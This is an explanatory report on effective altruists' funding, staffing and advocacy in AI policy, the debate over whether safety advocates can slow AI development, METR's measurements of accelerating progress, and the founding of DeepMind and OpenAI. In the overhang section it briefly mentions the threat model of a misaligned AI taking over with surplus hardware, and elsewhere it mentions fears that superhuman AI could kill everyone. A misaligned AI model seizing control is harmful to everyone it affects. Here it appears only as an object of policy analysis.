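# Effective altruists' influence on AI policy and on the pace of AI development

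## Who effective altruists are and what leverage over AI's pace means

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how money and time can do the most good. It began in the late 2000s with a focus on charity for the world's poorest people. Reducing the risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) has since become one of its main causes, and effective altruists have funded AI safety research, advised governments and taken jobs at the companies that build the most capable models. They have allies who never joined the movement, including computer scientists and campaigners. This report calls both groups "safety advocates". Members and outsiders alike are divided over whether safety advocates can change the pace of AI, meaning how fast the most capable systems improve.

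### From Singer to AI risk

The movement starts from an argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. He argued that anyone who passes a drowning child ought to pull the child out, even if doing so ruins their clothes. Since distance makes no moral difference, he reasoned, people who could save lives in foreign countries ought to do so too, even if they have to give up much more than a set of clothes.

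An explainer by the news agency AFP, which The Standard of Hong Kong carried in October 2026, describes organizations built on this idea. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to found GiveWell. It tried to work out how much good a charity did, whereas earlier charity raters had looked at overheads and executive pay. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give at least 10% of their income to fight global poverty.

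Singer argued that distance in space is no excuse for failing to help people. MacAskill and others extended this reasoning to distance in time. If people who will live centuries from now count as much as people alive today, they argued, then preventing a disaster that would end humanity matters more than almost anything else. This view, called longtermism, brought AI to the movement's attention, as did the rationalists, a neighbouring community that gathered online around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who was already arguing in the 2000s that an AI much smarter than people might kill everyone. Many people belong to both communities, and both count preventing human extinction among their highest priorities.

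The change took years and was never complete. The *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* found that global health and poverty was clearly the movement's leading cause in 2015, but that by 2024 opinion had spread out and animal welfare had joined the highest-rated causes. Zachary Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement but doesn't direct it. In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he said that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but that it would be false to equate EA with it.

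The movement grew steadily until 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the public face of EA, had gone into finance to earn a fortune he could give away, and was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. In 2024 a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. *CEA is growing again* (Li, 2026) reports that engagement with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes declined moderately in the two years after the collapse, then grew by 20–25% in 2025. These are the centre's own figures for its events and websites, so they are weak evidence of the movement's reputation elsewhere.

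### Who counts as an effective altruist

EA has no leader, spokesperson or membership roll, and its size depends on who is counted. Li counted 58,000 people who took at least one active step to explore EA in 2025, though most of them may only have opened three pages of a website. About 10,000 engaged repeatedly. Some 4,900 had begun to take substantial action, which the centre measures mainly by attendance at its conferences, and roughly 2,700 held jobs that the centre considers high-impact.

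Lists of people who have pledged to give are not a reliable count of effective altruists, because many pledgers take no part in the community and may not identify with it, as Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* pointed out. The *EA Survey 2019 Series* instead used its own respondents to estimate that 2,315 people were in the top two of five levels of engagement. It had answers from 926 such people and estimated that they were about 40% of the total. The definitions differ too much for a comparison with the 2025 figures, but both counts put the committed core in the low thousands.

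Prominent people who disown the label are harder to classify. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he is not a member of the movement. Karnofsky, his former roommate, married his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and now works at the company. Daniela Amodei said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Yet *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that a memo circulated in the White House in September 2026 listed both siblings among the builders of the EA network. Each side has a reason for its position. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its critics attacked the movement, and the memo's author, a political adviser to President Trump, wanted a target.

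If Amodei counts as an effective altruist, the movement obviously has a lot of power over AI, because he runs one of the world's leading AI companies. If he does not, its power inside that company comes from some of the staff and investors. Arguing about the label will not settle the question, so it is more useful to ask what a person tried to get a company or a government to do, and whether concern about AI safety was the reason.

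### Money and people

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who still supply most of its money. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

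Coefficient Giving spent just over $1 billion on all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), and is set to spend as much on AI alone in 2026. Robinson has said that global health has for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI. That may be true of the past, but the largest funder's 2026 budget suggests the reverse, since GiveWell announced a commitment of $175 million from Coefficient Giving for that year. The comparison is incomplete because GiveWell has other donors and Coefficient Giving has other health grants.

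The Survival and Flourishing Fund is one of two smaller sources of money that matter because they are closer to campaigns for restrictions on AI. It distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.3 million in grants, of which about $29 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

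The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, is more an ally of the movement than a part of it. Its *Financial Statements* for 2025 show spending of $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities and $5.8 million on marketing and communications. Grants to other charities were $7.3 million in its *2024 FLI Audited Financials*. The institute takes no money from big technology companies, according to its *Finances*, but one donor supplied 99% of its 2025 revenue.

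Newer money is arriving quickly. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people who seek or give grants, has estimates for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Many of its numbers are best guesses. For example, its 2026 estimate for Longview is the figure for the first half of the year, doubled.

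| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B | Technical AI safety, security, building the field |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | AI safety |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M | AI safety |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.3M | $20–40M | All causes, mostly AI |
| Future of Life Institute | $26.7M | no estimate | Grants for all causes |

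More money may come from AI companies' own staff. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and employees have pledged shares worth billions of dollars (NDTV, *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*, 2026). In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects a wave of gifts once staff at Anthropic and OpenAI can sell their shares. These donors are in an awkward position on the pace of AI development, because the money for safety work grows with the value of the companies whose pace is in question.

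The number of people is small next to these sums. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated the equivalent of 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from a combined 400 in 2022. McAleese made an informed guess for each organisation based on its staff page and publications. One reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years rose with each revision, and suggested that the current technical count might be too low by 50–100%. As a count of advocates, however, the total is too high, because it includes officials at the European AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute, whose job is to carry out government policy. The field would be tiny even if the total were doubled. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic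 flight.

### The levers

Leverage is the ability to change a decision that would otherwise have gone differently. Safety advocates have several ways to get it.

Money is the most flexible form of leverage. A donor can keep a research group or a campaign running, and an investor can decide whether a new AI company gets started. People who care about safety also gain influence by taking jobs in a ministry or a company, where they draft the rules, run the tests or choose the projects. Advisers can only persuade, so their influence lasts only as long as someone in power wants to listen.

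A law can bind an unwilling company, but advocates need a legislative majority or a willing government to get one. Publicity influences both companies and governments by making a decision popular or damaging. When the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 100 million views, according to The Standard.

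People inside AI companies have two kinds of leverage that outsiders lack. Directors can vote to dismiss a chief executive or refuse a deal. Employees have bargaining power because skilled AI researchers are scarce, and they can use it to push for speed as easily as for caution. A threat to leave together can frighten management more than any letter from outsiders.

Few of these efforts aim at pace directly. The grants that Coefficient Giving highlights in its 2026 update pay for research and measurement: $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation researching how to align AI with human intentions, more than $70 million for the safety laboratory Redwood Research, and $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Such work could make AI safer whatever the pace of development. Tallinn's priorities are different. *Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026)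 divides them into "constructive" efforts, which accept that advanced AI may be coming and try to make it go well, and "restrictive" ones, which include certificates for large data centres, speed limits on training runs, liability laws, committees that could veto the release of large models, and global off-switches. Several of the restrictive measures would slow development if a government adopted them, but the fund behind them is a small fraction of Coefficient Giving's size.

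### Access, policy and pace

Arguments about the movement's power often fail to distinguish between access, influence on policy and influence on pace. Advocates have access when they can reach the people who decide, through a meeting, a job or a board seat. They influence policy when a government or company makes a different decision than it would have made without them. They influence pace when the most capable AI systems improve faster or slower because of them.

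The White House memo's list of family and professional ties is evidence of access. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, told AFP that the movement is now large enough to be "really influencing the world", which could refer to any of the three. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at an EA conference in October 2026, was more specific in the same Khaleej Times article, saying that without the movement's pioneers, nobody would take AI safety very seriously today. That claim is about public attention, which may or may not lead to policy. The pace of AI development can also change without government involvement. For example, someone who starts an AI company hoping to make it a careful one may push competitors to hurry.

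Four questions keep these apart:

1. Did the advocates get the decision they wanted?
2. Would it have happened without them?
3. Did it change the speed of development?
4. If so, in which direction?

The second question is about the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the action. Nobody can observe the latter, so the answer has to come from indirect evidence, such as the margin of a vote, drafts that predate the lobbying, or the behaviour of a similar government that nobody lobbied. The answer will often be a range of probabilities.

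In a hypothetical country, a safety group campaigns for a law that would make AI companies publish a risk assessment before they release a new model. Parliament rejected the bill by two votes last year. This year the group wins over three members who voted against it, and the bill passes. It would almost certainly have failed without the group. The country's largest AI company then hires thirty people to write the assessments. Each assessment takes six weeks and training a model takes five months, so the team can write while the model trains, and the release date doesn't change. The public learns more about the dangers, which may well justify the law, but AI improves as fast as before.

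Suppose instead that parliament had also banned all training for six weeks while officials wrote the rules. One measure of pace is the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. If the horizon had been doubling every four months and growth resumed at that rate after the ban, the horizon on any later date would be about 77% of what it would otherwise have been, assuming the company did not catch up. A rule that lengthened the doubling time from four months to five would have a much larger effect. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 28-fold instead of 64-fold. Either effect could disappear at the frontier if an equally capable company abroad continued as before.

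The safety law could also speed up AI development, which the people who asked for it might not expect. If the published assessments described a training method that competitors had not yet discovered, those competitors could copy it and progress faster.

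## The argument that safety advocates cannot change the pace, and the replies

For years many of the people most afraid of advanced AI made no attempt to slow it down. Katja Grace, in *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022), recalled that people around her had spent a decade and a half trying to design a superhuman AI of perfect goodness, yet thought it delusional to hope that enough people could agree not to build a dangerous one. Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, had by then collected a long list of reasons for not trying. The reasons people give support four different claims:

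1. Futility: nothing that safety advocates do affects when advanced AI arrives.
2. Policy without speed: advocates can change laws and company rules, but AI improves as fast as before.
3. Selective slowing: advocates can slow only the careful developers, which hands the lead to careless ones.
4. Backfire: advocates' efforts make AI arrive sooner.

The only people who deny that safety advocates can influence the pace of AI development are those who think advocacy is futile and those who think it changes policy but not speed. People who think advocacy has backfired believe that advocates have had a lot of influence over the pace and used it badly.

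### Who has held each claim

In a passage that Grace quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky came close to saying that slowing down is futile. He wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. The founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate every job, reached a similar view, though they welcome the prospect that Yudkowsky dreads. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. Both views still leave room for delay, since Yudkowsky's guess allows for a year and Barnett and colleagues accept that bans can hold a technology back for a while.

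People who think safety advocates can influence AI policy but not the pace of development often mean this as a reassurance. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay from the blog Astral Codex Ten, divides the race into computing power, models and applications. It concludes that concern for safety would affect the outcome so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. If that is right, Americans can have safety rules without losing their lead, but the rules are unlikely to slow AI development much.

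Scott Alexander's 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would mostly hurt the ones capable of feeling shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It would also endanger an alliance in which those companies paid for safety teams and let them study the latest models. He asked readers whether they would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. He made the dates up and admitted that a thirty-year delay might change the answer. Although he was worried about who would build superintelligence, his example has advocates delaying it by four or eight years, which would be an enormous effect on pace.

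Landau-Taylor (2025), an analyst of industrial economics, made the fullest statement of the backfire argument in his essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. He argued that safety advocates had inspired the leading AI companies by spreading the belief that superintelligence was achievable and immensely powerful, and that they were about to make the same mistake with governments. If advocates convince Washington that AI is the key to the future, he expects the government to fund military AI research, probably by the same researchers.

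The claim about the companies can be tested against the history of how DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded. The forecast about Washington looks less likely to matter than it did in January 2025, because private companies now spend so much on AI that a military programme would have to be huge to add much. Governments can also fund a technology while restricting it, as they do with nuclear power.

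Landau-Taylor had a separate objection to buying time. He wrote that American institutions are in decline, so a delay of five or ten years would leave the decisions to less competent officials. This is a problem for anyone who wants to wait for better government, but less so for those who want the time for technical research on controlling AI, since that research accumulates even while institutions get worse.

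### The premises

Put together, the usual reasons make an argument with five premises:

1. Several companies compete for the lead, so when one slows down another takes its place.
2. China competes with the United States, and American rules do not bind Chinese developers.
3. The profits and military advantages are too large for investors and governments to give up.
4. Many people are close to the same discoveries, so what one group declines to invent another soon will.
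5. A delay leaves chips and ideas unused, and developers catch up when it ends.

The conclusion is that safety advocates can have only a negligible effect on when AI reaches a given level. All the premises contain some truth, but the conclusion requires strong versions of them, in which replacement is almost immediate and catching up is almost complete.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). The plans that Fortune listed in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) add up to as much as $740 billion for 2026. Some of that money pays for things other than AI, but companies that have committed such sums will resist any rule that leaves their data centres idle.

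The same figures weaken the premise about independent discoverers. An inventor in 1876 could build a telephone in a workshop, but a frontier model requires so many chips that only a few companies and governments can afford them. As frontier models become more expensive, fewer people have to agree to slow their development. Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown, though she said she had little evidence.

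### The race as a game

The premises about competition amount to a claim about incentives, which Grace tested with a simple game. Two players each choose whether to build powerful AI. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. Grace then added a chance that, if either player builds, everything is destroyed and each player loses ten units. The table gives the average result for player A and then player B.

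| What they do | No risk of catastrophe | 50% risk | Certain catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A builds | 9, −10 | −1, −10 | −11, −10 |
| Both build | −1, −1 | −6, −6 | −11, −11 |

When there is no risk of catastrophe, each player does better by building, getting 9 instead of 0 if the other holds back and −1 instead of −10 if the other builds. Both therefore build and get −1, when they could have had 0 by both holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which people usually have in mind when they call slowing down irrational. When catastrophe is certain, nobody gains by building, even if the other player builds. At a risk of 50%, each player's best choice is to do what the other does, so both will hold back if they trust each other and race if they don't.

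The game changes when the risk, *p*, reaches 45% and again when it reaches 90%. Building alone has a payoff of 9 − 20*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 45%. If a rival builds, the payoff is −1 − 10*p* for building and −10 for holding back, so building is better until *p* reaches 90%.

Grace made these numbers up, and she pointed out that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. If catastrophe means a loss of 100 units, building alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of only about 8%. The 90% threshold stays the same, because in the game a second builder adds no danger once the first has started. If instead the first builder creates a 10% risk and the second adds more than another eight percentage points, holding back is the better choice even against a rival who builds.

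The players may also disagree about the risk. With Grace's original payoffs, a player who puts it at 1% will build no matter what. A second player who puts it at 50% will expect this and build too, since −6 is better than −10. One confident developer can keep everyone racing, including people who think the race may kill them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes this predicament among AI executives and researchers, who increasingly saw a race they could not safely slow on their own and were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. Advocates can therefore change the result either by convincing the confident developer or by getting a rule that binds everyone. In the version without risk, a fine of more than nine units makes holding back the better choice whatever the other player does, provided someone can detect the building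 and collect the fine.

Detection and punishment are hardest between countries. Alexander called China the biggest problem for regulation and thought an agreement sounded really hard. But when he said this to people who work on AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than the technical problem of making AI safe, and he conceded the point. Grace argued that if only fear of China keeps the United States from restricting AI, then China could propose a mutual slowdown and expect the Americans to accept. The US government has tried to slow China directly by restricting exports of AI chips.

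Grace also built a more complicated model in which each player divides effort between safety and speed. In one example, AI built without any safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into speed and would use the technology somewhat less well than the first player. Half of the first player's safety work also benefits the rival, but a player who works only on safety has no chance of winning. The first player's best strategy is still to work only on safety, although most people would expect racing to be better, because making the likely winner's AI half safe is worth more than an even chance of winning without safety. This result depends on the rival using the safety work. Grace considered her models flawed, and claimed only that the right speed depends on numbers that nobody knows.

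### Whether technology is inevitable

Barnett and colleagues base their argument on cases of simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in April. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues argue that AI follows the same pattern, because the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020 and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

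These examples are good evidence that losing one inventor changes little, but they don't show what would happen under a chip shortage or an enforced ban, which would hold back all the inventors at once. Two years is also a long time in AI, since at the rate of progress in late 2026, the time horizon of the best models would grow about a hundredfold over that period.

Barnett and colleagues discuss technologies that societies restrained. They dismiss nuclear power because coal, oil and gas were available instead, and human cloning because it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. They consider nuclear weapons the proper comparison, since nothing else can do what they do, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. They conclude that nobody can prevent a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, though delaying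 it may be possible. The essay therefore supports the view that AI will eventually automate most work, but the dispute about pace is over when that will happen, and the essay leaves open whether it will be in 2030 or 2045.

Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, denied that technologies arrive in a fixed order. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts, and builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two millennia. Drago's modern examples are more relevant to pace. Governments subsidised renewable energy before it could compete with fossil fuels, and donors who expected no return funded OpenAI's start as a nonprofit. Drago believes choices like those donors' brought general AI decades closer. Nobody has measured this effect, but if Drago is even partly right, a small number of people changed the pace considerably, though in the direction safety advocates fear.

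Drago also called the Mechanize thesis unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that a technology which failed to appear was not decisive enough. He pointed as well to the market for talent, where Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher a billion dollars and had to raise the offer by half before the researcher accepted. A company would not pay that much for someone whom the next inventor could replace within weeks. Mechanize itself ended its essay by asking software engineers to join and "accelerate the inevitable".

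Jan Kulveit raised another objection, that the thesis treats humanity's capacity to act together as constant. Humanity is not a very coordinated agent now, but Kulveit thinks it is becoming more of one, and that a civilization with intentions could choose its path through the possible technologies.

### Grace's replies

Grace first replied that societies often restrain technologies. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Concerns about safety or ethics have also held back nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and new recreational drugs. Researchers in the 1970s organised a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments and then agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar Conference. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning or the genetic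 modification of babies, although no treaty forced countries to agree on this. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of embryos.

Neglect can also slow a valuable technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace took this as a sign that economic forces are weaker than people think.

Grace's list counters the claim that valuable technologies always advance at full speed. It is less convincing on AI, because most of the examples offered neither quick profit nor a decisive military use. The strep vaccine would have saved many lives, but no country would have fallen behind its rivals without it. Grace also included nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but wondered whether some of them are simply not useful. Nuclear weapons are the closest match to AI as a source of power over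 rivals, and their record is mixed, because treaties limited their spread but did not prevent the first countries from building them.

She went on to answer the other objections:

- Slowing down does not require a world government. People avoid eating sand without a treaty, because eating sand is bad for the person who does it. If AI would kill its builders, accurate information about the danger could do much of the work. Stigma and similar laws in different countries can also coordinate behaviour.
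- Nor does it require sabotage. Researchers can decline to work on dangerous projects, funders can move money to safer ones, and laboratories can publish less of what helps their rivals.
- Safety advocates would not be betraying friends in the laboratories by asking for caution. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, feared that regulation would fail and would make enemies of AI researchers. Grace replied that many researchers share the worry and that none of them has a right to endanger everyone else.
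- Even if the movement cannot afford the conflict, other people can act. Advice that is useless to one group or country may be useful to another.
- Ignorant regulators can still slow things down. They often do so by accident, and it takes much less understanding to obstruct a project than to improve it.
- A short delay is worth having. One year gives eight billion people another year in which research, politics and public opinion can change, as opinion did in February 2020 when Covid-19 spread.

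Grace also thought that persuading people was easier than her colleagues supposed. The median machine-learning researcher in her survey gave AI a 5–10% chance of causing human extinction or something comparable. Nearly half of the more than 550 researchers whose answers were cited in a 2023 TIME essay saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if anyone built high-level machine intelligence. But many researchers who believe this continue to build AI, so agreement about the danger is evidently not enough. This is partly because, as in the game, a worried player still races against a confident one.

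The reply about ignorant regulators has a drawback that Grace mostly passed over. Rules that obstruct AI indiscriminately may also obstruct safety research, which needs access to capable models. If a slowdown halves the speed of both AI development and safety research, the gap between them stays the same unless researchers spend some of the extra time on work that does not depend on new models.

Grace took no firm side on one group of objections, which favored saving any slowdown for later. Faster progress now might make later progress smoother, and safety research might be more productive when more advanced models exist to study. She thought these considerations could go either way, and said her own support for slowing AI was tentative.

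### Overhang

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, opposed slowing down partly because it could create a capability overhang, or unused room for progress. If a government bans large training runs while factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better algorithms, the first developer to train a large model after the ban can jump ahead. Shah argued that this would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over, because it would have more hardware and more efficient methods available. He also thought that restrictions would fall mainly on safety-conscious companies, and that his own limited effort was better spent on making AI safe than on preventing it.

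Even if the ban delayed every level of AI, the jump could be dangerous because people would have less time to adapt between one level and the next. So overhang is partly an objection to slowing down and partly to the claim that slowing works. The effect on pace depends on how much of the lost time developers recover.

The size of the overhang, meaning the progress developers could quickly make up once a restriction ends, depends on what the restriction covers. If it bans only training, chips still accumulate, though fewer of them if companies buy less because they have no new models to sell. Limits on chip production would reduce the stockpile further, although researchers could still improve their algorithms. If new models speed up the search for better methods, a ban on them also slows that search, which reduces the overhang.

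### The trend in AI progress

AI progress has sped up while advocates were warning about it, which can look like proof that they cannot slow it. The usual measure of that progress comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave the same tasks to AI models and to people with relevant expertise, and timed the people. The length of task that the best models could complete half the time, measured by how long people took, had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

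By November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The horizon grows tenfold in a year at this newer rate, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate.

The exact ratio of the two doubling times deserves little confidence. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, and when METR (2026) revised its tests in January, it warned that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. It had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks, and the rest were estimates. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes how much people read into the chart, which covers software engineering but is often used as evidence about all knowledge work.

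METR found similar evidence in a separate investigation from August to October 2026, when it examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that the overall speed had doubled, but thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

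Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Employees guessed that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR said its own estimate might be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

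Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. Grace had listed this kind of secrecy as a way for one laboratory to slow its rivals. Secrecy also protects profits, so Anthropic might well have removed the evidence without any concern for safety.

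In September, in the middle of the period METR was studying, Dario Amodei published an appeal for the industry to slow down. The acceleration up to then shows that a company whose leaders worry about the pace of AI development had roughly doubled its own pace. It cannot show that the appeal failed, because it happened before the appeal was published.

None of these figures shows how fast AI would have improved without safety advocates. If advocates lengthened the doubling time from 3.3 months to 3.6, the horizon after two years would be about a third lower than it would otherwise have been, but the chart would still show a dramatic acceleration. If they instead sped up AI by shortening the doubling time from four months to 3.6, the chart would look the same. A difference of this size would also be too small to detect within METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

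People who follow AI closely were surprised by how fast it progressed. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If experts misjudge the actual pace by this much, they can't estimate very precisely what the pace would have been without safety advocates.

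### How much a delay changes

Although the trend cannot settle who influenced it, it can be used to work out how much a known delay would matter. If the time horizon doubles every *T* months, then after *t* months it is 2^(*t*/*T*) times its starting value. A delay of *d* months means that progress has had only *t* − *d* months. Dividing one by the other gives the share that remains:

2^(−*d*/*T*)

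Six weeks is about 1.38 months. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a six-week delay leaves it at 2^(−1.38/3.6), or about 77%, of what it would have been on any later date. AI reaches each level six weeks later.

| Delay to the whole frontier | Horizon if doubling takes 7 months | Horizon if doubling takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 87% | 77% |
| Six months | 55% | 31% |
| One year | 30% | 10% |

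A delay of a given length reduces capability more when progress is faster. Overhang makes the reduction smaller by letting developers make up lost time. If they made up half of a six-week delay, the horizon would end up at about 88% of what it would have been without the delay, instead of 77%, and if they made up all of it, the delay would have no lasting effect.

The calculation also assumes that every company at the frontier waits. Suppose two companies are level and only one pauses for six weeks, the length of Anthropic's own delay in 2026. The company that paused then has a best model with 77% of its rival's horizon, but the best model in the world is as good as it would have been without the pause.

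A company with a lead can delay the frontier by waiting, but by no more than the length of its lead. If it is three months ahead and waits six weeks, it is still ahead afterwards, and its wait delays the frontier by the full six weeks. If it is only three weeks ahead, a rival overtakes it halfway through, and the wait delays the frontier by three weeks.

This assumes that the rival's speed stays the same. A rival that learns from the leader's published research or released models would slow down if the leader stopped supplying them. But a rival might speed up if investors and researchers moved to it because they saw a chance to take first place. Each new company that catches up with the leaders also shortens the front-runner's lead, which reduces the time a cautious leader can gain by waiting alone.

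## Founding and funding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

The claim that safety advocates have made AI arrive sooner rests mainly on the history of three companies. People who feared advanced AI introduced DeepMind to its first major investor, helped to start OpenAI, and led Anthropic's first two rounds of funding. How much this sped up AI depends on who else would have built similar companies and when.

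### DeepMind

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist, and two colleagues in Britain were looking for money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the brain can do. Few investors were interested, since AI had disappointed people for half a century. One of the colleagues, Shane Legg, connected Hassabis to the circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to *Book Review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. The technology investor Peter Thiel was one of the institute's donors.

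Metz, Weise and colleagues reported in *Ego, fear and money* (2023) that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time) in DeepMind.

Jaan Tallinn came to DeepMind by a similar route. He doubted that AI was dangerous until he spent four hours with Yudkowsky in an airport restaurant in March 2009, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He then invested in DeepMind and joined its board, hoping to "displace money that doesn't care". Landau-Taylor calls him a critical early investor, but Tallinn has written that his fund missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

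Around 2012, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis told Elon Musk that a colony on Mars would not save humanity if superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk had not thought of this, and he soon invested in DeepMind to monitor the technology.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $650 million. The founders had insisted that nobody use their technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered them more money but refused these conditions, so concern about safety probably affected who bought the company. Musk had also tried to buy DeepMind, and Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, according to *Book review*, a different essay on Mallaby's history. The oversight board first met in August 2015, but by then Google owned all of DeepMind, and Musk had no say in what it did.

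### OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of emails made public in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman was using the futility argument as a reason to build. Anyone who believes that nobody can change when AI arrives has little reason to fear that a new laboratory will make it arrive sooner.

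A month later, Altman proposed making safety "a first-class requirement" and having five people govern the technology, including Musk, Bill Gates and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

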